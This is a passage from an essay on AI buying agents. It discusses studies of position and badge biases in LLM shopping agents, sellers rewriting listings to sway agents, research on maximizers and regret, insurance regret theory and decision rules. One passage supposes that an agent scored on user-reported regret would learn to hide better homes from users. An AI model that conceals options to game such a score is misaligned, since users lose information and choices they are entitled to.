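A product's position can still affect an agent's choice when the agent sees every listing. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight products on one screen, so the agents didn't need to search. They randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time, and about five times as often when the same product was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the left column. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row.

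An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8 and 9 percent. Allouah and colleagues measured the label's effect separately from that of position. The better position that comes with the label can more than make up for this small drop, so the result is consistent with CAVEAT, where sponsored placement did the most damage.

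Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias also appeared when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Sellers can exploit such habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three-quarters of cases sales didn't change significantly, but in one case the product's share rose by almost 24 percentage points.

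People respond to these cues too, though usually less. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models and a group of people choose between pairs of products, some with an added line such as a claim that the product was a best seller. The line made people 10 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 13 points for GPT-5 and 37 for Claude Sonnet 4. Some response is sensible, since some of the added lines gave reasons to buy, such as an expert recommendation or a two-for-one offer. The effect almost disappeared when the agent learned that the user didn't trust experts, so stating clearly what the user values can help more than a general warning about bias.

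### How a seller can exploit "good enough"

A platform that knows an agent's standard can show it the most profitable home that just passes. How much the user loses depends on whether the standard was right. If each look takes 2 points off the user's result and the standard is 80, the user loses 2 points, because accepting the first home leaves 78 and an honest search was worth 80. If each look takes off only 0.02 points and the agent still accepts 80, the user loses about 18 points, because a search with the right standard was worth 98. In CAVEAT, the agents that failed on the large catalog stopped once a option met the user's minimum requirements, although the user had asked for the best and looking further took little effort.

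A correct standard doesn't protect the user completely, because a seller who hides a fee can make a home worth 60 look like one worth 80. A platform can also manipulate an agent that judges the market by the first listings it sees. If the first page shows only poor homes, the agent lowers its standard, and the next mediocre home looks good. Human salespeople have long done the same by showing buyers an overpriced wreck first.

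Sellers have good reason to try to get their products recommended by AI, and Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) note in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that retailers already change their web pages to do so. Their model shows that even an honest shortlist can mislead the person who makes the final choice. Suppose a shopper used to compare an excellent product with a poor one and bought the excellent one. An assistant now correctly shows the two best products, the excellent one and a fairly good one. The quality gap is smaller, so the price difference stands out, and the shopper may switch to the cheaper product even though the loss in quality outweighs the saving. This theoretical result depends on people overweighting whatever stands out, but it applies to any agent that leaves the user to pick from a few finalists.

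An agent can defend itself against much of this. It can set its standard before opening a listing site, basing it on the user's needs and public sales records instead of the first page of results. It can search several sites, sort the listings by the user's criteria and compare full costs. Instructions alone did little in CAVEAT or in Allouah and colleagues' experiments, so the software around the model should check how much of the market the agent has covered before letting it stop. This kind of checking made runs take 2.6 times as long in CAVEAT, but that delay hardly matters when buying a house.

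## Are people who seek the best worse off, and does that apply to an agent?

The search rules above account for the time and money spent searching and the homes missed along the way. Psychologists have also studied whether people who insist on the best, called maximizers, enjoy what they get less than satisficers, who settle for good enough. If thorough searching makes buyers unhappy, an agent that reads all 400 listings could find a better home and leave the user less pleased with it. Studies fairly consistently find that maximizers feel more regret. The link to general unhappiness is weaker and depends on the questionnaire, and the evidence comes from people who made their own choices.

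### The maximization scale

Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) wrote the questionnaire that most of this research uses, in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*. People rate 13 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One is "I never settle for second best". Others are about switching between radio stations, struggling to pick a video and rewriting letters to friends. Five other statements measure how prone people are to regret. The researchers gave both sets to 1,747 people in seven samples, including students, health workers at a seminar, travelers at a train station and people waiting for jury duty.

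Maximizing had a correlation of 0.52 with regret, 0.34 with depression and −0.25 with happiness, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The square of a correlation is the share of variation two measures have in common, which is about 27 percent for maximizing and regret. For maximizing and happiness it is only 6 percent, so plenty of maximizers are happy. The correlation with happiness also varied between samples, from −0.10 among 401 Canadian students to −0.34 among 72 students at Swarthmore College.

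Regret seems to explain much of the link between maximizing and happiness. When Schwartz and colleagues adjusted for people's regret scores, the association shrank from −0.25 to −0.08. They warned against reading this as cause and effect, since they had measured regret but not changed it.

They also asked the Canadian students about a recent purchase of either about $5 or about $500. Students with higher maximizing scores had compared more products, taken longer to decide and felt slightly worse about what they bought. The largest difference was in how much they thought about what they could have bought instead. Adjusting for the students' general happiness changed these results only a little.

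### Higher salaries, lower satisfaction

Feeling worse might be acceptable if the result is better. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed students through a job search in their final year. In November 2001, 548 students at 11 colleges and universities answered the first survey, and the researchers followed up in February and May. Maximizers, the half with higher maximizing scores, accepted jobs that paid $44,515 on average, compared with $37,085 for satisficers, the other half. But maximizers rated their satisfaction with the job at 7.02 on a scale from 1 to 9, while satisficers rated theirs at 7.58.

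The salary result rests on far fewer than 548 people, because many students didn't answer the later surveys or had no job by May. The statistics for the salary analysis imply a sample of about 125. The $7,430 gap is also unadjusted. After adjusting for sex, university rank, grades, subject and other factors, Iyengar and colleagues found that each extra point on a nine-point maximizing scale was associated with $2,630 more pay. The students also rated the jobs they had accepted rather than the experience of doing them. Those ratings are poor evidence of later satisfaction, just as a home buyer's mood at closing is poor evidence of how they will like the house in two years.

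Maximizers didn't get significantly more interviews or offers. They relied more on company rankings, career offices, family and friends, and this reliance statistically accounted for part of their higher pay. They also fantasized more about jobs they weren't pursuing and more often wished they had pursued more options. Once Iyengar and colleagues adjusted for both, the association between maximizing and satisfaction halved, from −0.28 to −0.14, and was no longer statistically significant.

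This fits the idea that dwelling on other options makes people less satisfied with the one they have. But disappointment with a job could also make a student wish they had looked at more jobs. Students reported that wish and their satisfaction in the same survey, so the data can't show which came first.

### Do maximizers get better results?

*Maximizers versus satisficers* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2007) found worse results for maximizers in a more varied group of 360 adults around Pittsburgh, nearly half of them recruited through social service organizations. Participants reported which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced, from ruining clothes in the laundry to having a mortgage or loan foreclosed, and rarer outcomes counted more. The association between maximizing and good outcomes was −0.26, or −0.13 after adjustment for other decision habits, decision-making skill,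 age, education and social position.

The maximizers in Pittsburgh were more likely to put decisions off but also more likely to decide on the spur of the moment, which doesn't sound much like careful searching. Parker and colleagues suggest that people who postpone a choice may end up making it in a hurry. Maximizers also scored somewhat lower on a test of decision-making skill, which checked, among other things, whether people judged ground beef differently when it was described as "20% fat" rather than "80% lean". Parker and colleagues add that the causation may be reversed, since people who have had bad luck or made poor decisions may try harder to get the next one right.

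The two studies can both be right. Parker and colleagues suggest that the students may have concentrated on salary because it is easy to compare, and neglected other things that make a job satisfying. An agent that ranks homes by price and floor area could make the same mistake. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, cite research in which maximizers had more good outcomes and more bad ones, because someone who applies for more jobs gets more offers and more rejections. The more recent evidence on money favors maximizers, who reported better financial wellbeing in two studies by Silber, Hoffmann and Belli (2024), *When “good enough” is not good enough*.

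### The goal and the search

Some of the measured link between seeking the best and unhappiness may come from the questionnaire. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, argued that many of its statements have little to do with wanting the best. A person who agrees that "renting videos is really difficult" is saying that choosing is hard. Anxious or indecisive people will probably agree more often, so it would not be surprising if scores on such a scale correlated with unhappiness.

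Diab and colleagues kept three of the original statements and added six about seeking the best option, such as "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes". They gave both scales to 191 students. Higher scores on the old scale were associated with indecisiveness, neuroticism and lower life satisfaction, but scores on the new one had no significant link to any of these. The new scale also better predicted how thoroughly students said they had searched before real choices, such as buying a car or renting an apartment. Its scores still correlated with regret, but less strongly than the old scale's (0.27 compared with 0.45). Wanting the best may therefore bring some regret without making a person generally unhappy.

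By 2016 researchers had published 11 scales based on conflicting definitions of maximizing. Cheek and Schwartz proposed separating the goal of choosing the best from the strategy of searching for alternatives and comparing them. They treat regret and difficulty in deciding as causes or consequences of maximizing, not as part of it. In their review, scales that mainly measure the goal don't appear to predict unhappiness, dissatisfaction with life or depression, while scales that measure searching and comparing often do predict lower life satisfaction. Schwartz was also the lead author of the 2002 paper, so this revises his own earlier work.

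*Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions, and Re-Maximize More* (2025) used 2022 shopping records from Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, rather than questionnaires to measure how far individual shoppers followed a maximizing strategy. It reports that maximizers gave up more often before deciding and regretted more afterward, yet maximized again when they had to decide a second time. This supports the link between searching and regret in real purchases, but it doesn't show that maximizers were less happy in general.

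### What the combined studies add

The meta-analysis *Going to Extremes* (Belli, 2018) pooled 196 results from 57 papers. Maximizing had an average correlation of −0.10 with positive measures such as happiness and life satisfaction, and 0.48 with negative ones such as regret, depression and anxiety. Both figures are adjusted for unreliable questionnaires, which puts them further from zero than the raw results. The link was stronger for regret than for depression and anxiety. But in studies that measured maximizing with the scale by Diab and colleagues, maximizers did better on the positive measures.

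Belli also describes a study in which Chinese maximizers reported higher wellbeing than European and American ones. The suggested explanation was that maximizers suffer where there is more to choose from. Belli tested this using national income as a rough measure of how many options people have, and found no clear effect. But maximizers did do worse on the positive measures of wellbeing in countries with more personal freedom. That might mean that being responsible for a choice is harder on maximizers than having many options. This is only a hint, because freedom made no difference to the negative measures and countries differ in many other ways.

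A later and much larger meta-analysis by Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2022), *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*, covers 683 results from 108 papers and 47,245 people. Maximizers had lower wellbeing, but the gap was smaller when the situation let them focus on the process of choosing rather than the outcome. Belli and colleagues also expected simpler choices to help, but only some of their measures of complexity supported this.

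Most of these results are correlations, so they can't establish that seeking the best makes people unhappy. *Choosing to be happy?* surveyed a large national sample and found that older adults were less likely to maximize, which was associated with better wellbeing two years later, even after adjustment for negative life events. That order of events gives a little support to a causal link. An experiment by Kmett, Arkes and Jones (1999), which Diab and colleagues cite, points the other way. High school students who had to use a decision aid that made them consider colleges carefully were more satisfied with their choice than students who didn't use it. Careful comparison with good support may be quite different from struggling through the options alone.

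### When an agent does the comparing

None of this suggests that a thorough search by an agent would find a worse home. A person who spends weeks comparing homes may feel worse because they keep thinking about the ones they gave up, but an agent can do most of that comparing without the user seeing it.

Cheek and Schwartz define maximizers as people who both want the best and search for it, so they exclude someone who wants the best product but simply buys the one rated highest in *Consumer Reports*. A user who asks an agent for the best home and accepts its recommendation is in much the same position. If searching and comparing are what make maximizers worse off, this user should avoid much of the harm.

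Cheek and Schwartz also predict that people will be unhappiest if they want the best and search for it but can't find it. An agent makes finding it more likely. People in the job study wished they had pursued more options, and an agent can address that complaint by checking everything on the market and telling the user so. If the agent stopped at listing 14 of 400, a maximizer would have good reason to wonder about the other 386. A satisficing agent could easily cause this kind of user more regret than an optimizing one.

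A longer search by the agent should affect satisficers less than maximizers. Schwartz and colleagues argue that a person with a "good enough" standard can ignore additional options, so the extra searching shouldn't bother them unless it delays the purchase or gives them more to read.

Whether a thorough search is worth it depends on how much of the harm still reaches the user. In the job study, maximizers were 0.56 points less satisfied on a scale spanning 8 points, or 7 percent of the range. In the earlier search example where each look took little effort, holding out for the right standard instead of accepting 80 gained the user about 8 points out of 100. Comparing job satisfaction with the fit of a home is crude, but if seeking the best caused the whole drop in satisfaction and all of it passed to the user, it would cancel most of the gain. If only a quarter of it did, the loss would be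 less than 2 points and the thorough search would clearly be worth it.

### What the agent can't take over

A user who picks from a shortlist still has to compare the finalists and give up all but one. Schwartz and colleagues cite experiments in which people offered six jams or chocolates were more likely to buy, and more satisfied, than people offered 24 or 30, though later experiments have often failed to find such an effect. Three finalists are probably few enough to avoid this problem, but a short list doesn't prevent the user from dwelling on the rejected options.

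In one experiment in the 2002 paper, 84 students played an online game in which they offered a share of between $8 and $15 to a computer that imitated earlier players. If it refused, nobody got anything. In one version, the students learned the smallest offer the computer would have accepted, so they could see how much more they could have kept. Maximizers were less satisfied with their results in general, but the extra information didn't lower satisfaction even among them, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that maximizers may have protected themselves by making lower offers when they knew they would find out the smallest acceptable one. The stakes were tiny compared with a house, but the result is a reason not to assume that telling the user honestly about the alternatives will upset them.

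An agent also can't control how users compare themselves with other people. In another experiment, 54 students solved word puzzles next to someone who secretly worked for the researchers and was either much faster or much slower. Maximizers with a faster neighbor ended up in a worse mood and with a lower opinion of their own ability. Satisficers changed little, although the direct difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Cheek and Schwartz cite later work in which maximizers felt regret if somebody else's choice turned out better, even when their own had exceeded their expectations. Even if an agent finds the best home on the market, the user may still regret the purchase after visiting a friend who bought a bigger one for less five years ago.

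### Who feels responsible

Letting an agent choose may also change whom the user blames. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of telephone service. Bad service from a monopoly isn't the customer's fault, because there is no alternative, but putting up with it becomes a personal failure once there are several companies to choose from. By this reasoning, a user might feel less to blame for a disappointing house if the agent chose it.

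That relief could be small when the user still gives the instructions and the final approval. Someone who hates the commute could blame the agent for choosing the house, which might hurt less than blaming themselves, but they would still have the commute. They could also blame themselves for forgetting to mention the commute or for trusting an agent with the decision.

Schwartz and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes prefer to let others decide. But experiments by Botti and Iyengar (2004), cited by Iyengar and colleagues, found that people can prefer to choose for themselves even when doing so leaves them less satisfied with the result. Choosers were less satisfied when the options were unattractive, but more satisfied when the options were good. A user with a tight budget and only poor homes to choose from might therefore gain the most from letting an agent decide, even if they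 would rather not.

Maximizers may also lose something they value by delegating a purchase. Kokkoris describes them as consumers who look for meaning in choosing itself, and Belli found that maximizing went with a slightly stronger sense of meaning and self-fulfillment, in contrast to its links with happiness and satisfaction. For some people, visiting houses and discussing kitchens is part of the pleasure of buying a home. Delegation removes much of that process and leaves the user with the outcome. In the 2022 meta-analysis, a focus on outcomes went with lower wellbeing among maximizers.

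These objections concern what the user does and sees, which the agent can adjust without searching less, so they don't justify stopping the search early. The agent can read every listing, then let a user who enjoys house hunting visit ten homes and show a single recommendation to a user who dreads it. It should keep the full list of rejected homes available in case either user asks.

In the studies of maximizers, nobody else did the searching for them, so the idea that an agent can spare the buyer the harm remains a reasonable guess. A good test would have people make the same real purchase, randomly vary who searches, how thoroughly, and how many rejected options the buyer sees, and then measure the buyers' satisfaction a year later.

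### Choices that are final

Reversibility seems to affect maximizers and satisficers differently. *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment by Rebecca Shiner in which students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favorites to take home. Some could swap the poster within a month, and others could not. Satisficers were more satisfied when the choice was final, and maximizers when they could still change it. In a follow-up, most students, especially maximizers, said they would prefer a reversible choice, though some of the most extreme maximizers wanted a final one to escape the worry of deciding.

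Choosing a free poster is very different from buying a house, and Shiner measured satisfaction soon after the choice. Still, the result fits a pattern in Belli's thesis, where maximizing was less strongly linked with regret and other bad feelings for consumer purchases than for careers or relationships. Belli suggests that this is because people can more easily undo a purchase. If so, studies of ordinary shopping may understate how bad maximizers feel after buying a home.

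The difference also affects what an agent should tell the user if it keeps looking for a better deal after a purchase they can still cancel, such as an insurance policy. A maximizer may welcome regular updates, but these may spoil a decision that a satisficer was happy to have finished with. The agent can keep comparing policies for both, but contact the satisficer only if it finds a saving above an agreed amount or a serious gap in their cover.

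## Should the agent try to spare the user regret?

An agent that limits its messages after a purchase already spares the user some regret. It could also weigh regret when it chooses, accepting a slightly worse option that the user is less likely to regret. Economists have had a theory of such choices since 1982, and it fits some real behavior. But people often misjudge how much regret they will feel, and an agent can reduce regret without improving the purchase.

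### Regret theory

David Bell proposed regret theory in 1982, and so did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. In standard expected utility theory, the value of an outcome depends only on that outcome. In regret theory, it also depends on what the rejected option would have given. Braun and Muermann (2004), in *The Impact of Regret on the Demand for Insurance*, write the formula for two options as

u(x, y) = v(x) + g(v(x) − v(y))

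Here x is what the person got, and y is what the other option would have given them in the same circumstances. The function v gives the ordinary value of each, and g turns the difference between those values into a feeling, which is regret if y was better and rejoicing if x was. The person picks the option with the highest average u, so the possibility of regret can influence the decision.

An insurance buyer usually has more than two policies to choose from. Braun and Muermann therefore compare the result with the best that any available policy would have given:

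u(w) = v(w) − k × g(v(m) − v(w))

In this version, w is the person's wealth afterward and m is the wealth the best choice would have left them, given the loss that occurred. The difference v(m) − v(w) is calculated regret. The function g and the weight k turn it into a penalty for felt regret, and a person with k = 0 ignores regret. Braun and Muermann assume that g grows faster than calculated regret, so one large mistake hurts more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

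### How regret changes a deductible

A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. Suppose a user can buy home insurance with a $500 deductible for $1,200 a year, or with a $2,000 deductible for $1,000. Each year there is a 10 percent chance of one loss larger than $2,000 and otherwise no loss. To leave out risk aversion, we measure value in dollars.

Suppose k is 1 and the regret penalty is the square of the gap divided by 1,000. In a year without a loss, the buyer of the $500 deductible has paid $200 more than necessary, which adds a penalty of 40. In a year with a loss, the buyer of the $2,000 deductible is $1,300 worse off, which adds a penalty of 1,690.

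| Deductible | Cost without a loss | Cost with a loss | Average cost | Average regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1,200 | 1,700 | 1,250 | 36 | 1,286 |
| $2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 169 | 1,369 |

An agent that ignores regret picks the $2,000 deductible, which saves $50 a year on average. One that includes regret picks the $500 deductible once k is above about 0.38.

This result depends on the shape of g. If regret were proportional to the gap, it would average 180 for the $500 deductible and 130 for the $2,000 one. That would favor the $2,000 deductible by the same $50. Proportional regret never changes the ranking, because the option with the highest average value also has the smallest average gap.

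Regret can also lead people to buy less insurance. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing $10,000, and full cover costs $1,000, the same as the average payout. In a year without a loss, a fully insured person regrets the $1,000 premium. In a year with a loss, an uninsured person regrets the $9,000 that full cover would have saved. Insuring 90 percent of the loss makes the regret $900 in either case. If people weigh regret by the square of its dollar amount, someone otherwise indifferent to risk would prefer this level of cover.

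Braun and Muermann proved a general version of this result. At a fair price, risk aversion alone would lead people to insure fully, but people who are also averse to regret buy less than full cover. At a price so high that risk aversion alone would lead them to buy none, they buy some. Regret therefore makes people hedge by buying partial cover.

Regret may help explain why people like low deductibles. Braun and Muermann cite a study of more than 4.8 million American drivers in 1962, in which 53.8 percent had the lowest deductible available and 45.7 percent had the next lowest. None of these drivers paid a premium in the range the study considered consistent with maximizing expected utility. Regret explains such choices only if insurance is expensive enough relative to the average payout, and Braun and Muermann concede that the highest deductibles available may have been too high for most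 people.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The formula for comparing two options can produce preferences with no top choice when it is applied to three or more. Suppose an agent rates three health insurance policies in each of three equally likely kinds of year.

| Policy | Healthy year | Injury | Long illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 70 |

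All three policies average 70. But if regret is squared, a user who compares only A and B prefers A, because A falls behind by 10 points in two kinds of year (a total of 200 when squared) and B falls behind by 20 in one (400). For the same reason, the user prefers B to C and C to A. An agent that compared two policies at a time could fall into what economists call a money pump, switching from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, with the user paying a cancellation fee each time.

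Defenders of the theory reply that taking A and giving up B is a different experience from taking A and giving up C, so circular preferences need not be an error. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden also extended the theory to choices among more than two options, and showed that a person with circular preferences between pairs doesn't have to keep switching forever or lose all their money. Braun and Muermann's formula also avoids the circle. When all three policies are available, each has gaps of 0, 10 and 20, so they tie and the agent has no reason to switch.

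But comparing the whole list creates another problem, because a seller that knew a buying agent's regret formula could change the agent's choice by listing a product that nobody wants. Suppose only A and B are for sale, so the user prefers A. An insurer then adds policy D, which is almost free and covers almost nothing. It rates 100 in a healthy year and 0 in the others. Nobody here would buy D, but in a healthy year A is now 40 points behind the best policy and B only 30. The squared gaps add up to 1,700 for A and 1,300 for B, so the agent switches to B. Braun and Muermann's version ignores any option that another option beats in every circumstance, but this doesn't exclude D, which is the best policy in a healthy year.

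### What people do to avoid regret

How anticipated regret affects people's choices depends partly on what they expect to find out. Braun and Muermann describe experiments, summarized by Marcel Zeelenberg in 1999, in which people chose between a risky gamble and a safe one. Everyone would learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some would also learn the risky gamble's result whatever they chose, and others the safe gamble's. Most people chose the gamble whose result they would see anyway, so they never found out what they had missed. Avoiding regret made some people more cautious and others less so.

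In a 2004 study, Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters found a similar pattern in the Dutch postcode lottery, where a player's postcode serves as the ticket number. Residents who don't play can easily learn that they would have won, because their neighbors did. The regret people expected to feel if they didn't play helped predict whether they would play this lottery, but not the national State Lottery, where people without a ticket never learn whether they would have won.

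A user with a $3,000 repair bill can work out exactly what the other deductible would have saved, just as someone who skipped the postcode lottery can find out that their postcode won. A home buyer rarely learns how life in the other house would have gone. An agent that tries to spare the user regret would therefore give regret more weight when choosing a deductible than when choosing a house, although a bad house does far more harm than a bad deductible.

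An agent that tries to spare the user regret might favor familiar products. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson (1992), shoppers who first imagined how they would feel about a wrong choice were more likely to prefer an expensive, well-known brand to a cheaper, lesser-known one. The agent's purchases would then be easier to defend but not necessarily better.

### How well people predict regret

Regret is unpleasant, so there is a case for letting users pay to avoid it. If the $500 deductible saves a user $133 worth of regret a year, it is worth an extra $50, just as a garden is worth paying for if the user enjoys it. An agent that ignored this would be substituting its own idea of what should matter to the user. But the agent has to choose before the user feels any regret, so it must predict how much the user would feel.

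People tend to expect stronger and longer-lasting emotions than they end up having. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists these errors as intensity bias and durability bias. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) looked for them in regret. Subway riders expected to feel much more regret after just missing a train than after missing it by a wide margin, and students expected the same of narrowly losing a contest. Both groups overestimated the difference. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance" they don't need.

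A similar experiment found the opposite, that losing narrowly caused more regret than people imagined. In *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008) had 92 students guess the order of prices of household goods. Each student made two guesses and picked the one that seemed more likely to be right. Some played for a chance to win $10, while others knew that no money was involved and only imagined losing. On a 225-millimeter line, players who learned that their other guess was right marked their regret at 145.5 millimeters on average, while students who only imagined this marked it at 104.4. The regret also affected their choices in a later card game, where 78 percent of those who had really lost narrowly refused an extra gamble, compared with 33 percent of those who had imagined it.

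Fernandez-Duque and Landers suggest that a consolation prize explains the difference. Losers in the 2004 contest got a decal worth about a dollar and had three minutes before reporting their feelings, so they could tell themselves they had won something. The 2008 result also has a weakness, because the analysis excluded 12 of the 30 narrow losers for doubting that the game was genuine. Those students felt less regret, and including them would lower the group's average to about 125.

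No team appears to have published a repeat of the 2004 studies that used the same procedure and a plan filed in advance. Related work gives mixed results. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, Sevdalis and Harvey (2007) found that people overestimated how much they would regret a failed negotiation but slightly underestimated their regret about course marks that were higher than they had expected. In *Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making*, Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016) had 108 people keep a diary for eight days. Participants expected to regret 70 percent of the decisions they were about to make but regretted only 30 percent of those they had made. Successful precautions may explain some of that gap, since participants also reported what they did to prevent regret.

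Overestimation therefore seems common but not universal. In the deductible example, k = 1 stands for the regret the user forecasts. If they would actually feel less than about 38 percent of that regret, the $2,000 deductible becomes the better choice.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers cite experiments by Crawford and colleagues (2002) in which people underestimated how much they would regret following bad advice and overestimated how much they would regret refusing good advice. Both errors make it more tempting to accept a recommendation. An agent that tells a user "you'll regret missing this one" exploits these errors, even if nobody designed it to.

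### Choices that people cannot change

People may also be happier with a choice they can't reverse. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), photography students who could later change their minds about which prints to keep liked their prints less than students who could not. Students didn't expect this to make any difference, and most wanted the chance to change their minds. *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, a researcher's post on the Leiden Psychology Blog, reports the same effect in several later studies and explains that the option to reverse makes people focus on whatever lowers their satisfaction. *Reversible decisions* (2013) describes three such studies that support the effect, though there appears to be no preregistered direct replication of the photography experiment. Maximizers may react differently, since those in Shiner's poster experiment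 were more satisfied when they could still swap.

An agent that cared only about satisfaction might choose "final sale" items and give up cancellation rights. This would be a bad trade for an expensive purchase. In the earlier example of a home that might prove a mistake, being able to undo the purchase for $10,000 raised the value of buying immediately from $15,000 to $39,000. The finding that people like a photograph a little more when their choice is final is weak evidence for giving up that $24,000 gain.

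The agent can secure the right to cancel, tell the user about it once, and check for defects itself before the deadline. This may preserve most of the protection of being able to cancel while letting the user feel almost as settled as if the purchase were final, since they don't have to keep reconsidering it. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents, though.

### Choosing well and hiding the alternatives

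Braun and Muermann distinguish between avoiding regret by making a better decision and avoiding it by suppressing information about the rejected option. Their model covers only the first, but an agent could do either.

In the river house example, one agent tells the user about both homes, pays for the inspection and gets them 84.8 points on average. In one case out of five, the river house has bad foundations, and the user ends up in the row house after paying to inspect a home they didn't buy. Another agent recommends the row house immediately and never mentions the river house. Its user gets 74 points and has nothing to regret. The second agent leaves its user almost 11 points worse off on average, but it could easily come out ahead if a company scored agents by how much regret users report, and training on that score would reward agents for hiding good homes.

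However, withholding only some information can increase regret. *The One That Got Away* (Feiler and Müller-Trede, 2022) found, in four preregistered studies of 150 to 800 people each, that people were more likely to feel regret when they did not see how the rejected option turned out. *Researchers have identified a "hidden source of regret"* (Warren, 2022) describes one study in which people shortlisted two of ten job candidates using imperfect scores, then hired one. People who never learned the other finalist's true ability regretted their choice more because they overestimated that candidate. In IESE Insight, Müller-Trede argues that more complete information could remove this undue regret from important decisions.

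These results don't contradict the lottery study. Learning that a rejected option was excellent hurts, but most runners-up are less impressive than people imagine. A user who has seen two homes and bought one may feel better if the agent also passes on the inspector's report about cracks in the other. An agent that tried to prevent regret through secrecy would have to hide the second home completely, which would also take away the user's chance to choose it. The user might still find out, because a home buyer can look up old listings, and people often want to know what they missed even when the answer brings regret, according to The Psychologist's *We have a strong urge to find out what might have been* (2021).

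Some users may prefer not to know whether another option would have been better. Bell's *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983) considers people who would pay to avoid the regret of a wrong decision, and Braun and Muermann note that this can include paying not to learn how the rejected option turned out. An agent can respect such a wish if the user expresses it and can no longer act on the information. For example, a user who has closed on a house may ask not to hear about cheaper homes on the same street. Not telling a user about a cheaper insurance policy is different, because the user can still cancel their current one and switch.

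## Which rule should choose among the finalists when the odds are uncertain?

An agent that is honest about the alternatives still has to recommend one without knowing how the purchase will turn out, even after an inspection. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for such choices. These rules often select different options from the same short list, mostly because they give different weight to bad outcomes whose chances nobody knows well.

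Suppose the agent has narrowed the search to three homes, and the user could also keep renting. Home A is a large old house in an area where prices are rising, B is a smaller house nearby, and C is a new apartment with a builder's warranty. The table shows how much the user would gain or lose compared with today, in thousands of dollars, including what living there is worth to them. For simplicity, exactly one of the three scenarios in the table happens.

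| Option | All goes well | User must move early | Hidden defect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 120 | −80 | −60 |
| Home B | 80 | −20 | 10 |
| Home C | 40 | −10 | 20 |
| Keep renting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated chance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### Expected money and expected utility

For home A, the expected gain in money is

0.8 × 120 − 0.1 × 80 − 0.1 × 60 = 82

Home B comes to 63, C to 33 and renting to 0, so an agent that goes by expected money recommends A.

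That may be bad advice for a user whose whole wealth is $100,000, because an early move out of home A would leave them with $20,000. Economists account for this by assuming that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Under this assumption a person is risk averse, because a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility is the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. With his formula, losing $80,000 takes away about twice as much utility from this user as gaining $120,000 adds.

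With wealth in thousands of dollars, the expected utility of home A is

0.8 × ln 220 + 0.1 × ln 20 + 0.1 × ln 40 = 4.98

Home B scores higher, at 5.06, so the agent should recommend it to this user, who values Home A as much as a certain gain of $46,000 and Home B as much as a certain gain of $58,000. For a user who starts with $500,000, the figures are $76,000 for A and $62,000 for B, so the agent should recommend A. The recommendation changes from B to A at a starting wealth of about $138,000. An agent that doesn't know the user's starting wealth therefore can't tell which home to recommend. There is also the question of who decides how steeply the curve should bend.

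The best-known argument for expected utility comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954). Savage set out a few conditions for consistent preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if they had a probability for every event and maximized expected utility. Under one condition, the sure-thing principle, a user who would prefer B if they knew they were staying in the area, and also if they knew they were leaving, should prefer B without knowing which will happen.

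### When nobody knows the odds

The probabilities in the example are easy to dispute. An agent might estimate the risk of a defect from inspection records, but the risk that this user will have to move is harder to estimate because it depends on an employer, a marriage and perhaps a sick parent. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso argue in *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2010) that many decisions in life are like this. In their example, a student choosing a college can score each one on field biology, music and social life, but may be wrong about the scores, about how much each will matter in two years, and about how it will feel to be there. Some influences, such as the roommate, can't be estimated. They argue that a student who makes up probabilities for all this because decision theory requires them may make a worse choice.

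This objection applies fully to AI agents, unlike Simon's point about limited computing power, because it concerns missing information. Schwartz and colleagues stress that no amount of processing power can supply that information.

But the agent may not need a precise figure. Suppose it knows only that there is some chance t of trouble, split equally between an early move and a defect. The expected gains are

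A: 120 − 190t

B: 80 − 85t

C: 40 − 35t

Home A has the highest expected gain if t is below 38 percent, B if it is between 38 and 80 percent, and C above that. An agent that ranks the homes by expected gain can recommend A without knowing whether t is 10 percent or 30. For the user with $100,000 and logarithmic utility, B is best if t is anywhere from 14 to 71 percent. That range covers most guesses a reasonable person would make, so this user hardly needs a precise probability.

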